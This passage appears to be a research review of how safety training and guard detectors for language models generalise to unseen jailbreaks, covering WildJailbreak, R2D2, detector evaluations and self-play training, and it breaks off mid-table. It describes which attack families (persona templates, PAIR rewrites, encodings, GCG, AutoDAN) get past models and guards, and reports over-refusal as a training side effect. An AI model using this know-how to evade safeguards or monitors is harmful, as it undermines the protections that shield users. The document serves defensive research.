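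Jailbreaks can succeed without making a request look safe to the model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured two signals in Llama 3.1 8B, one for recognising harm and one for refusing. Persona templates suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. PAIR's rewritten requests suppressed the harm signal, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. Only the code disguises closely resembled harmless prompts. In all three cases, some recognition of harm appeared after the model had started answering, too late to stop it. Fine-tuning the model so that the two signals rose together cut the average success rate of four attacks by more than three quarters.

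If this holds more widely, the kind of template in the training data matters as well as the number. Twenty persona templates would give a model practice in refusing requests it already recognises as harmful, but little practice in recognising harm hidden in code.

### When a few templates might be enough

The shortcut argument assumes that the wrapper is easier to recognise than the intent. That may not be true of a model that learned a great deal about harm in pretraining. In the earlier calculation, an intent signal three times as strong as the wrapper signal would carry 90% of the weight, and the guard would classify requests in new wrappers correctly even after training on one-sided data. This requires the model to understand the disguised request, so a model that can't read an encoding has no intent signal to use.

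In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model has such knowledge but fails to use it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse plain harmful requests, then attacked it with four kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data. Its internal activations for these attacks overlapped with those for harmless requests, much as Jain and colleagues had found. But when they sampled 128 answers to each attack and counted only the safest one, the attack success rate fell by 60% on average, and to below 10% for jailbreak templates from the internet.

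They conclude that the model knows enough to refuse but that training fails to make it use that knowledge. However, the test is very generous, because a model that refuses an attack just 2% of the time has a 92% chance of refusing at least once in 128 independent tries. The result therefore shows that the model could refuse, but not that it was close to doing so reliably.

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. The researchers wrote jailbreaks asking for hate speech about minority groups, using four broad strategies and thousands of fictional settings. They trained the model to prefer refusals to its own harmful answers, but left one strategy out of the training, which presented the hateful claim as an exercise in logic. The model withstood 6% of attacks using that strategy before training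 and 39% afterwards.

Training on three strategies therefore helped the model resist a fourth, but the model generalised better to a new target group. In a separate run that left attacks on Native Americans out of the training data, the share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 32% to 73%. Training eliminated 60% of the successful attacks on the unseen group, compared with 35% of those using the unseen strategy. This compares only one group with one strategy, and all the attacks sought hate speech. Brito and colleagues also included no harmless prompts, so the model may have learned to refuse anything phrased like a jailbreak.

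The training task may matter too. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes models that learn to draft an answer and then check whether it is safe. Training them this way on WildJailbreak alone improved resistance to several kinds of attack, more than ordinary training on a larger number of WildJailbreak examples did. This may be because the harmful content is more explicit in the draft than in the disguised request, so the check depends less on recognising the template. But WildJailbreak is a varied collection, not a handful of templates, and adding other kinds of jailbreak further improved resistance to TAP, which was absent from training.

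Training on a few templates is most likely to be enough when the model can already understand the disguised request, the templates differ from one another, and harmless requests appear in them as often as harmful ones. To check this, the developer still needs to test the model on both kinds of request in templates from families it was not trained on.

### Templates chosen because they beat one model

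Song and colleagues' results suggested that attacks chosen because they work on one model may not be the most useful for training another. This can be true even when the two models had the same training.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked on 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. The models came from 25 collections of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs on each collection and two separate runs of the same safety training on each pretrained model. The pretraining runs on one collection differed only in their random seed, which determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The safety training runs differed only in the order of the examples. Each model answered every prompt 20 times.

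| What differs between the two models | Correlation across prompts | Best template stays best |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety training examples | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Pretraining run, same data | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 | not given |

The figures for the best template come from a subset of prompts built from 91 templates. The same template would stay the winner by chance about 1% of the time, so 27% is well above chance. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so the winner was partly a matter of luck, but this also affects the 67% figure. Even when one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25% of the time on a model from a different pretraining run, compared with 2% when only the safety training differed.

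Repeating a pretraining run with the same seed did not reproduce the same weaknesses. The correlation was 0.844, only slightly higher than with a new seed. Tiny differences in how the hardware performs the calculations seem to change the outcome of training. The pretraining data had more influence on how often a model broke overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

For a developer who keeps the 20 best of 91 templates, this is less damaging than one would expect from the 27% figure. The most effective 10% of prompts on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run, so most of the chosen templates would still be useful examples. The greater risk is that one of the 71 discarded templates may be the most effective attack on the next model. Testing templates on models from several pretraining runs, or keeping some that failed, would reduce that risk.

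If the developer keeps the same pretrained model and only repeats the safety training, the ranking should be more stable. But when Chang and colleagues repeated the training, they only changed the order of the examples. A developer would add the winning templates to the training data, and they did not test which templates worked after that. Their models are also small, and their automatic judge missed so many refusals that correcting for its errors lowered the average success rate from 53% to 28%. However, on the four models whose responses they labelled by hand, results were still more similar between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs.

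## How well does training on known jailbreaks carry over to unseen ones?

Training on known jailbreaks usually helps a model resist unseen ones, but much less than it helps against the attacks in the training data. Experiments with a public training set from 2024 show that some of the apparent improvement is over-refusal.

### The WildJailbreak experiments

Jiang and colleagues had mined thousands of tactics from chatbot users' prompts. In *WildTeaming at Scale* they also describe how they used those tactics to build WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompts with replies for a model to imitate. It has four types of prompt:

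| Type | Number | How they made it | Reply to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote requests in 13 categories of risk | Refusal |
| Plain harmless request | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote requests that only look dangerous | Answer |
| Harmful jailbreak | 82,728 | A model rewrote the harmful requests using two to seven tactics | Refusal |
| Adversarial benign prompt | 78,706 | A model rewrote the harmless requests in the same way | Answer |

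They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 300,000 general instructions and 50,000 prompts of each type. For comparison, they trained one model on the general instructions alone, with refusals removed, and another on those instructions plus public safety data, which included "Do Anything Now" prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues.

| Training data | ASR, plain HarmBench requests | ASR, "Do Anything Now" prompts | ASR, WildJailbreak attacks | Refusal of TrustLLM's templates |
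|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| With public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 63.5% |
| With WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 86.8% |

Training on the public safety data more than halved the attack success rate on "Do Anything Now" prompts but barely changed it on WildJailbreak's attacks. It also made little difference to how often the model refused the simple templates in TrustLLM. The model seems to have learned to resist little beyond the collection it trained on.

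The comparison is not clean, however, because the public data also contained two collections of human preferences between pairs of replies, which may have been poor fine-tuning data. Jiang and colleagues point out that the preferred reply in a pair is better than the other but not necessarily good. The model's ASR on plain requests even rose slightly. The improvement on "Do Anything Now" prompts therefore probably came from the jailbreak prompts, but the same prompts might have helped against other attacks if the rest of the data had been better.

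The same program made WildJailbreak's training and test prompts from the same pool of tactics, so its 1.7% does not measure performance on unseen attacks. The 14.0% on "Do Anything Now" prompts is more informative, but even these attacks may not have been entirely new to the model, since some users whose prompts supplied the tactics may have pasted in well-known templates.

### Harmless jailbreaks improved resistance to harmful ones

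Jiang and colleagues then left out parts of WildJailbreak to see what each contributed.

| Parts of WildJailbreak used | Over-refusal, adversarial benign prompts | ASR, WildJailbreak attacks | ASR, "Do Anything Now" prompts | ASR, plain HarmBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.2% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% |
| Jailbreaks, harmful only | 54.8% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 32.1% |
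| Jailbreaks, harmful and harmless | 2.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| Plain requests and jailbreaks, harmful only | 54.4% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 5.7% |
| All four types | 1.6% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% |

A model trained only on the harmful jailbreaks resisted almost all of WildJailbreak's own attacks. But it refused more than half of the harmless jailbreaks, and it resisted "Do Anything Now" prompts no better than a model trained only on plain requests. Adding harmless jailbreaks to the training data cut over-refusal to 2.8% and the attack success rate of "Do Anything Now" prompts from 44.3% to 16.0%.

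This fits the shortcut argument, since harmless prompts in the same style stop the model from refusing prompts based on style alone. The same pattern appears in the last two rows of the table, where adding both kinds of harmless prompts cut the ASR on "Do Anything Now" prompts from 36.7% to 14.0%.

The benefit did not extend to TrustLLM's templates, about 80% of which the model refused whether or not its jailbreak training included harmless examples. The harmless examples also made the training set larger, so balance may not explain the whole improvement.

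The model needed training on both plain requests and jailbreaks. Training on plain requests alone nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but the model still answered most of those wrapped in jailbreaks. Training on jailbreaks alone left an ASR of 20.8% on plain requests. A developer who wraps all 500 requests in templates should therefore also train on the unwrapped versions.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data. Adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general instructions made a clear difference, but they needed up to 60,000 to get more than 95% satisfactory replies. Satisfactory replies included both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

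### New wording without a disguise

A request can also be unfamiliar without using a jailbreak. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, tested such requests, starting with 100 harmful ones from JailbreakBench. For each one, they generated about 1,000 paraphrases and about 1,000 related questions that might lead to a similar answer. They neither told the generating model to use jailbreak tactics nor revised the questions after seeing a target model's replies.

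The table gives the share of the 100 requests for which at least one, or at least ten, of the 1,000 new versions got a harmful answer.

| Model | Original request | Paraphrases, at least 1 | Paraphrases, at least 10 | Related questions, at least 1 | Related questions, at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 67% | 38% | 89% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 53% | 24% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 68% | 33% | 89% | 68% |
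| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 92% | 84% | 99% | 89% |

The first three models refused every original request. Even repeating each request 100 times, with some randomness in the replies, got harmful answers to only 2% or 3% of the requests. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the developers had used these requests in safety training, though outsiders can't confirm that. If so, the models had learned to refuse these particular requests much more reliably than other versions of them.

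GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only about 4% of the related questions and 2% of the paraphrases, so the high figures depend on having 1,000 tries. They also depend on the automatic judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 500 harmless replies as harmful, 1,000 harmless replies would include at least one false success 86% of the time, but almost never ten. The figures for at least ten successes are therefore more trustworthy. By that measure, related questions still got past GPT-4o on 68% of the requests.

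A stricter test on GPT-4 counted a question as successful only if at least three of four replies were harmful. Under this test, related questions succeeded for 82% of the requests and paraphrases for 41%. Some related questions differed quite a bit from the original, and the success rate was lower for those more similar to it. On GPT-3.5, however, the rate was still close to 80% at a cosine similarity of 0.7.

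A developer who holds out both templates and requests from training still hasn't tested the model on new wordings of requests it has learned to refuse.

### Detectors that recognise the disguise

Guard models can have the opposite problem, catching a request in a familiar disguise but missing it when it is stated plainly. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared specialised detectors with general chatbots that were simply asked to label a prompt as harmful or harmless. It used 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. The harmful disguised prompts were 3,557 requests in templates, 548 with encodings or other text changes, and 60 PAIR attacks.

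| System | Harmful requests caught, disguised | Harmful requests caught, plain | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

The headings of the two detection columns appear to be swapped in the paper's table. The order used here matches the paper's separate results for each category of harm, which cover only plain requests.

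LLM Guard caught 80% of the disguised requests but almost none of the same kinds of request made plainly. This is partly because its developers built it to detect jailbreaks, but it shows that a detector can do well on known attacks without judging whether a request is harmful. NeMo, which used GPT-3.5 with detailed instructions, did much better on plain requests but flagged nearly a fifth of the harmless prompts.

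The results also differed by type of disguise. Mariaccia and colleagues plot the rate for each family but give a number only for the weighted average, in which templates count for about 70%, encodings 19% and PAIR 11%. They report that the general models did well on templates and less well on PAIR, while specialised detectors often failed completely on encodings. A detector that missed every encoded request could score at most 81%, so LLM Guard's average of 79.9% is consistent with catching nearly all the templates and PAIR attacks and almost no encodings.

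The false-positive rates come only from plain harmless prompts. The overall score leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak templates, so it does not penalise a detector that flags every template it recognises. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it provided the first labels for the dataset, although people reviewed the harmful and borderline ones.

Chatbots sometimes answered prompts that they had labelled harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had labelled this way, and Mistral Large answered more than half. This fits the conclusion of Wang, Qin and colleagues that models can fail to apply what they have learned.

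### Ten months of new templates

People keep writing new templates, so a detector trained once will gradually fall behind. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly this happens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks used 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on templates. The researchers used the votes to simulate which templates people would have tried each day. Most of the other jailbreaks came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, after extensive relabelling by hand.

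A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on the first month of data and tested on the remaining nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose slowly, from 0.2% to 5.5%. However, the 3,000 prompts came from 76 templates, an average of about 40 prompts per template, and popular templates kept appearing long after the first month. The result therefore does not show that the detector caught nearly 95% of unseen templates.

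Piet and colleagues then tried self-training, in which each week's detector labelled the new prompts as harmful or harmless and the next week's detector learned from those labels. People labelled only the first month of data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the self-trained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as one retrained every week with human labels. The fixed detector caught 95.8%.

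Self-training works when new templates resemble old ones closely enough for the current detector to label most of them correctly. Each retraining then extends what it can recognise. Starting with only one week of labelled data, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for one retrained with human labels. When retrained monthly instead of weekly, the self-trained detector caught only 95.6%, no better than one that was never retrained.

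The self-trained detector was nearly perfect on ten months of human-written templates, but it failed on attacks that didn't resemble anything in the data. It caught 9% of the 1,600 prompts that Piet and colleagues made with AutoDAN and 12% of the 1,200 they made with GCG.

The dataset may have encouraged this. All the jailbreak templates contained harmful requests, and the harmless prompts came from ordinary chatbot users, with jailbreaks removed. The detector could therefore do very well by recognising templates, as in the one-sided version of the running example. The attackers in this experiment also never tried to avoid detection.

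Piet and colleagues proposed a second detector that tests whether a template works on other requests, so it does not rely on the template's wording. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply, a language model separates the prompt into a template $t$ and a request $x$. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the template and sends them to a small chatbot. If the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system labels the template a jailbreak.

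This method caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG prompts. Among the prompts that had got a harmful answer, it caught 51% and 79% respectively. It did worse than the self-trained detector on the ordinary dataset, catching 81.5% of jailbreak attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. It is also too slow to run on every prompt, so its best use may be to find new templates for people to review and add to the training data.

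### Five hundred copies of one request

Results on unseen attacks also depend on what the test prompts have in common. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found that one published test set contained hundreds of prompts that had the same underlying request and differed mainly in an added string of characters. The prompts came from an attack called SAA, which puts a request in a template and uses a search program to find the string to add.

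The researchers built a replacement set with 850 different requests, using the same template and strings. They tested both sets on MTK, a detector that reads a chatbot's internal activations and compares them with those for 1,600 reference prompts. They measured AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. They also measured how many attacks MTK caught with its threshold set to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts.

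| Chatbot | AUROC, one request | AUROC, 850 requests | Caught, one request | Caught, 850 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.851 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral | 0.981 | 0.978 | 100% | 99.9% |
| Vicuna | 0.850 | 0.745 | 2.6% | 1.8% |

Repeating one request inflated MTK's AUROC on Llama 3 and Vicuna. It had little effect on the share of attacks caught, which was already very low on three of the four chatbots. A detector can have an AUROC above 0.9 and still catch almost nothing, because the attacks may score higher than most harmless prompts but fall just below the threshold.

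Near-identical prompts get similar scores, so a small change in the threshold can determine whether nearly all of them are caught or none. On Llama 2, allowing the false positive rate to rise from 5.4% to 7.6% increased the share of SAA prompts caught from 11.4% to 100%. A test set of 500 such prompts may give a narrow margin of error, but it provides little more information about new attacks than a few prompts would.

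The prompts used to set the threshold can also make results misleading. When Tehabsim and colleagues set it using tidy, curated instructions, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across 12 families on Llama 2, but it also flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real users instead of the intended 5%. When they reset the threshold using real users' prompts, the average fell to 57.0%, so much of the apparent success against unseen attacks had come from flagging too many prompts.

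They also tested whether examples of one attack help with others. They replaced 200 of the 800 plain harmful requests in MTK's reference prompts with SAA prompts and, as a control, replaced 200 with other plain harmful requests.

| Chatbot | SAA caught, control | SAA caught, with SAA examples | Other 11 families, control | Other 11 families, with SAA examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
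| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The examples greatly improved detection of SAA on three of the four chatbots, but not on Mistral. Detection of the other families improved little or not at all on Llama 2 and got worse on the other three chatbots. MTK uses the examples for comparison, so a guard model fine-tuned on them may behave differently. Still, a developer who adds a new family of attacks to the data should retest detection of the old ones.

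### Holding out whole families

Accuracy also fell sharply in other recent tests when the attacks came from a new source. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compares guards on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate overall, was 57 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts. Granite Guardian had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points. The difference is partly because the new prompts were harder, with their harmful purpose hidden in a plausible context, while the public ones were more openly harmful.

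Fomin's probes transferred unevenly to unseen datasets. When each dataset was held out of training in turn, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% in HarmBench, although both consist of plain requests. Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data, but they changed the held-out results by only −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points.

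False alarms can also rise on unfamiliar data. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a classifier trained on one dataset flagged an average of 47% of harmless prompts in other datasets and missed 17% of the harmful ones. A different design flagged only 33% of the harmless prompts but missed 26% of the harmful ones.

A developer might instead try to detect when a new kind of attack appears. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, held out each of 11 attack methods in turn and built a monitor that compares recent prompts with the known methods and raises an alarm only if none of them fits well. In simulated streams of attacks that switched from a known method to an unseen one, the monitor's two main versions detected the switch 46% and 65% of the time, with very few false alarms.

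The further a new jailbreak method was from the nearest known one, the more reliably the monitor recognised it as new, with a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 methods. Missing a close relative of a known attack may be less serious than it sounds, since a guard trained on the known attack has a better chance of catching a similar one.

Qian and colleagues also added the monitor to two existing guards. On its own, MTK blocked 40% of the attacks that had originally succeeded in these streams, and Prompt Guard 2 blocked 30%. Adding the monitor, which sent every prompt for closer review after an alarm, raised these rates by 7 to 10 percentage points. For these figures, the researchers counted the known attacks at the start of each stream and assumed that the closer review would stop every harmful reply.

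Some results are much more encouraging. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to strengthen or weaken the output of some of a chatbot's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and left the chatbot's own weights unchanged. They used at most 120 training examples, half of them harmless. The harmful half was split equally between plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. They tested the add-on on 2,115 harmful prompts from nine kinds of attack, six of them absent from training.

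| Chatbot | Attacks rejected, no defence | Attacks rejected, fine-tuning | Harmless prompts answered, fine-tuning | Attacks rejected, AttentionSwitch | Harmless prompts answered, AttentionSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 87.5% | 97.1% | 10.4% | 99.4% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek | 61.7% | 99.8% | 13.4% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 43.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Vicuna | 77.8% | 99.0% | 23.6% | 100% | 93.6% |

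Ordinary fine-tuning rejected attacks about as well as AttentionSwitch, but the fine-tuned models answered few harmless prompts, and their MMLU scores fell to about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights on 120 examples had broken it. We can learn little from this about fine-tuning on a large and varied mixture, as in the WildJailbreak experiments.

AttentionSwitch suggests that a few examples can be enough to bring out a model's existing ability to refuse. The evidence is limited because the averages include the three kinds of attack in the training data. Obidov and colleagues also tested ordinary harmless prompts and harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, but they didn't test harmless requests in jailbreak templates. Llama 3.1's refusal rate on the prompts that sounded dangerous rose from 7.6% to 14.0%.

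The best result on unseen attack families is for a narrower problem, detecting prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn, and its detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks and flagged no harmless prompts. All four families have the same goal, which may help the detector recognise attacks whatever their wording. Constitutional Classifiers, which let through only 4.4% of attacks that used held-out techniques, had a similar advantage because they covered only chemical weapons. A general guard model has to recognise many kinds of harmful request and the many ways of disguising them.

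## Are iteratively generated attacks better training data?

A developer whose guard model misses harmful requests disguised in new ways can collect more templates or have a program write attacks against the guard while it trains. Attacks made during training seem to help more than an equal number of fixed ones. In the most careful experiment, fixed attacks produced about half as much improvement as continually updated ones. But both sets of attacks used reusable templates, so the experiment shows that updating attacks helps, but not whether writing them by search does.

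### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks that a program makes against it. Researchers usually write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\max_{a\in A} L(\theta, a(x))\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is a harmful request, and $A$ is the set of disguises an attacker could use. The loss $L$ is high when the model answers the disguised request. The attacker picks the disguise that works best on the current model (the inner maximum), and the developer adjusts the weights to lower the resulting loss (the outer minimum).

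Nobody can try every disguise, so a developer with a static attack set $S$ trains on that instead. Since $S$ is only part of $A$,

$$\max_{a\in S} L(\theta, a(x)) \;\le\; \max_{a\in A} L(\theta, a(x))$$

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in some templates doesn't guarantee that it will refuse them in others. For example, a model trained on 20 templates can learn to refuse requests in all of them and still answer a request in a twenty-first.

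Static attacks also become less useful as training continues. Suppose the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model refuses. The correction to the logit of $p$ is then proportional to $1-p$, so an attack that the model refuses 10% of the time produces a correction 90 times as large as one that it refuses 99% of the time. Once the model reliably refuses all 10,000 wrapped requests, further training on them changes it very little, whereas a new search would look for prompts that it still answers.

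*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) includes a small demonstration with logistic regression, a far simpler classifier than a language model. One version trained on the original data plus ten copies that a program had altered to fool an earlier, frozen model. The other trained on alterations that the program recalculated as the weights changed. Fresh attacks then succeeded 15.4% of the time against the first version and 0.8% against the second. In such a model, the most damaging small change to an input depends directly on the weights, so the old alterations stop being the worst ones as soon as training moves the weights. *AEGIS* (2025) similarly reports that a prompt-injection defence trained on a static set missed new attacks.

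Updating has a limit of its own, however. The inner maximum covers only the attacks that the search program can find.

### R2D2 and the attacks it never saw

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, a safety training method that searches for new attacks while the language model trains. It used a search program called GCG, which took about 20 minutes to make one attack on a high-end processor. R2D2 used eight attacks at each of 500 training steps, and making those 4,000 attacks from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 hours of processor time. It instead kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them a little at a time, so the whole training run took 128 hours of processor time (16 hours on eight processors). Every 50 steps, it reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

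The model minimised

$$-\log\bigl(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\bigr)\;-\;\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives a particular reply to the attack $x$. GCG tries to make the harmful reply $t$ more likely, and the first term does the opposite. The second term makes a fixed refusal more likely. The third is the loss on ordinary instructions, which helps the model stay useful.

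The natural comparison is Zephyr, a chatbot that other developers built from the same base model without R2D2. These are the attack success rates for both on HarmBench:

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt, another gradient-based search | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| None (plain requests) | about 66% | 14.2% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
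| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 resisted GCG and its close relative, but PAIR and TAP, which write ordinary prose, worked nearly as well as before. GCG found almost nothing that worked on this model, while PAIR found a working prompt for about half of the requests, so a failed search is weak evidence of safety.

The result for human-written jailbreaks may not show strong generalisation, even though R2D2 had trained on no templates. Zephyr answered plain requests just as often as jailbroken ones, so it had very little safety training for a jailbreak to get past. R2D2 may simply have learned to refuse harmful requests, which would lower both rates. A model trained to refuse plain requests would have been a useful control. A model trained on a frozen pool of GCG attacks was also needed to tell how much the updating contributed.

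Mazeika and colleagues concluded that broad robustness may require training on several dissimilar attacks. R2D2's training also seems to have modestly reduced its general ability. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and knowledge, compared with 6.5 for the instruction-tuned version of the same base model.

### Fixed attacks with fresh replies

In ordinary fine-tuning, the replies in the training data are fixed along with the attacks, so both can go out of date. In May 2026, Han and colleagues kept the attacks fixed but had the model write new replies throughout training, a method they call on-policy consistency training.

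The attack set started with 100 HarmBench requests, each paired with one PAIR attack. Some of the public attacks didn't work on the models to be trained, so replacements were generated until more than 90% of the requests had a working attack. The set was then frozen.

For comparison, they used the fine-tuning method of Irpan and colleagues, in which the model learns to repeat its own recorded refusal of the plain request. In the new method, a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher. The student reads the attack $\tilde{x}$ and writes its own reply $y$. The teacher reads only the plain request $x$ and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that reply. The loss for token $t$ is

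$$\delta_t=\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log \pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student's probability for the token, $\pi_T$ is the teacher's, and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. Suppose the student begins to agree, with a word to which it gives a probability of 0.8. A teacher that has seen the plain request might give that word 0.001, and the loss is then $\ln 800$, or about 6.7. If both give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.9, the loss is zero. Averaged over the student's replies, this is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that Lee and colleagues used for distillation but with the roles of student and teacher reversed. The student therefore gets corrected on the mistakes it currently makes, whereas fine-tuning shows it only finished refusals.

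Han and colleagues tested three models on PAIR attacks for 100 other requests. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate adaptive attacker against each defended model. Each attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts on each of 83 requests.

| Model | Fixed attacks, no defence | Fixed attacks, fine-tuning | Fixed attacks, new method | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, fine-tuning | Adaptive, new method |
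|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the fixed attacks the two methods were practically equal. The adaptive attacker separated them on both Qwen models.

The adaptive figures in the table come from the appendix, because Han and colleagues report the fine-tuning result inconsistently. Their results section gives attack success rates of roughly 12% on Qwen3-4B and 4% on Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning, compared with 0% and 1% for the new method. According to the abstract, fine-tuning stopped 87% of attacks on average, but according to the introduction, the attacker succeeded on 87% of the requests, which must be a slip. The appendix implies that fine-tuning stopped about 90%. Its rates are probably the most reliable, since they correspond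 to 14, 10 and 0 of the 83 requests and come with margins of error. The new method does better than fine-tuning in every version.

The zero for fine-tuning on gpt-oss-20b is not a success, because fine-tuning ruined the model. Its score on GPQA, the specialist science test, fell from 62.6% to 3.5%, compared with 57.6% after the new method. However, the new method seriously damaged Qwen3-8B, cutting its GPQA score from 57.1% to 37.9% and its score on a mathematics test from 80.8% to 59.2%. Part of the difference between the methods may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights and was ten times higher for fine-tuning on all three models.

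All the training attacks used role-play or invented scenarios, and the adaptive attacker started from examples of the same kind. The experiment therefore tests resistance to new attacks of a familiar kind, not to ciphers or gibberish strings. It does show that training on the same 100 attacks can produce quite different levels of robustness. If one study trains on templates and another on PAIR attacks, their results may differ because of the training objective rather than the data.

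### One model on both sides

In self-play, the model also writes the attacks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a plain request to get past the defender, which then answers the rewritten request. The guard model WildGuard judges the exchange, and the model learns in both roles from rewards based on those judgments. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of those, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

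The game behind this is another min-max problem, written with a reward instead of a loss:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(y_A,y_D)\bigr]$$

The attacker $\pi_A$ writes the prompt $y_A$, the defender $\pi_D$ writes the reply $y_D$, and the reward $r$ is negative when the reply is unsafe. Liu and colleagues prove that if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender's replies are safe for every prompt. The defender can always refuse, which gives a reward of zero, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker would do better by always sending that prompt, so the two would not be at equilibrium.

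This guarantee covers only what the judge counts as safe, and a defender that refused every request would satisfy it. Real training also doesn't reach an exact equilibrium, and the rewards that Liu and colleagues used in practice include terms that the theorem leaves out.

Other versions trained only as the defender, against static attack sets. These results are for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Some versions also trained on ordinary instructions, because training on the game alone made the model worse at conversation.

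| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak attacks | ASR, "Do Anything Now" prompts | ASR, HarmBench jailbreaks | Harmless jailbreaks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 99.2% |
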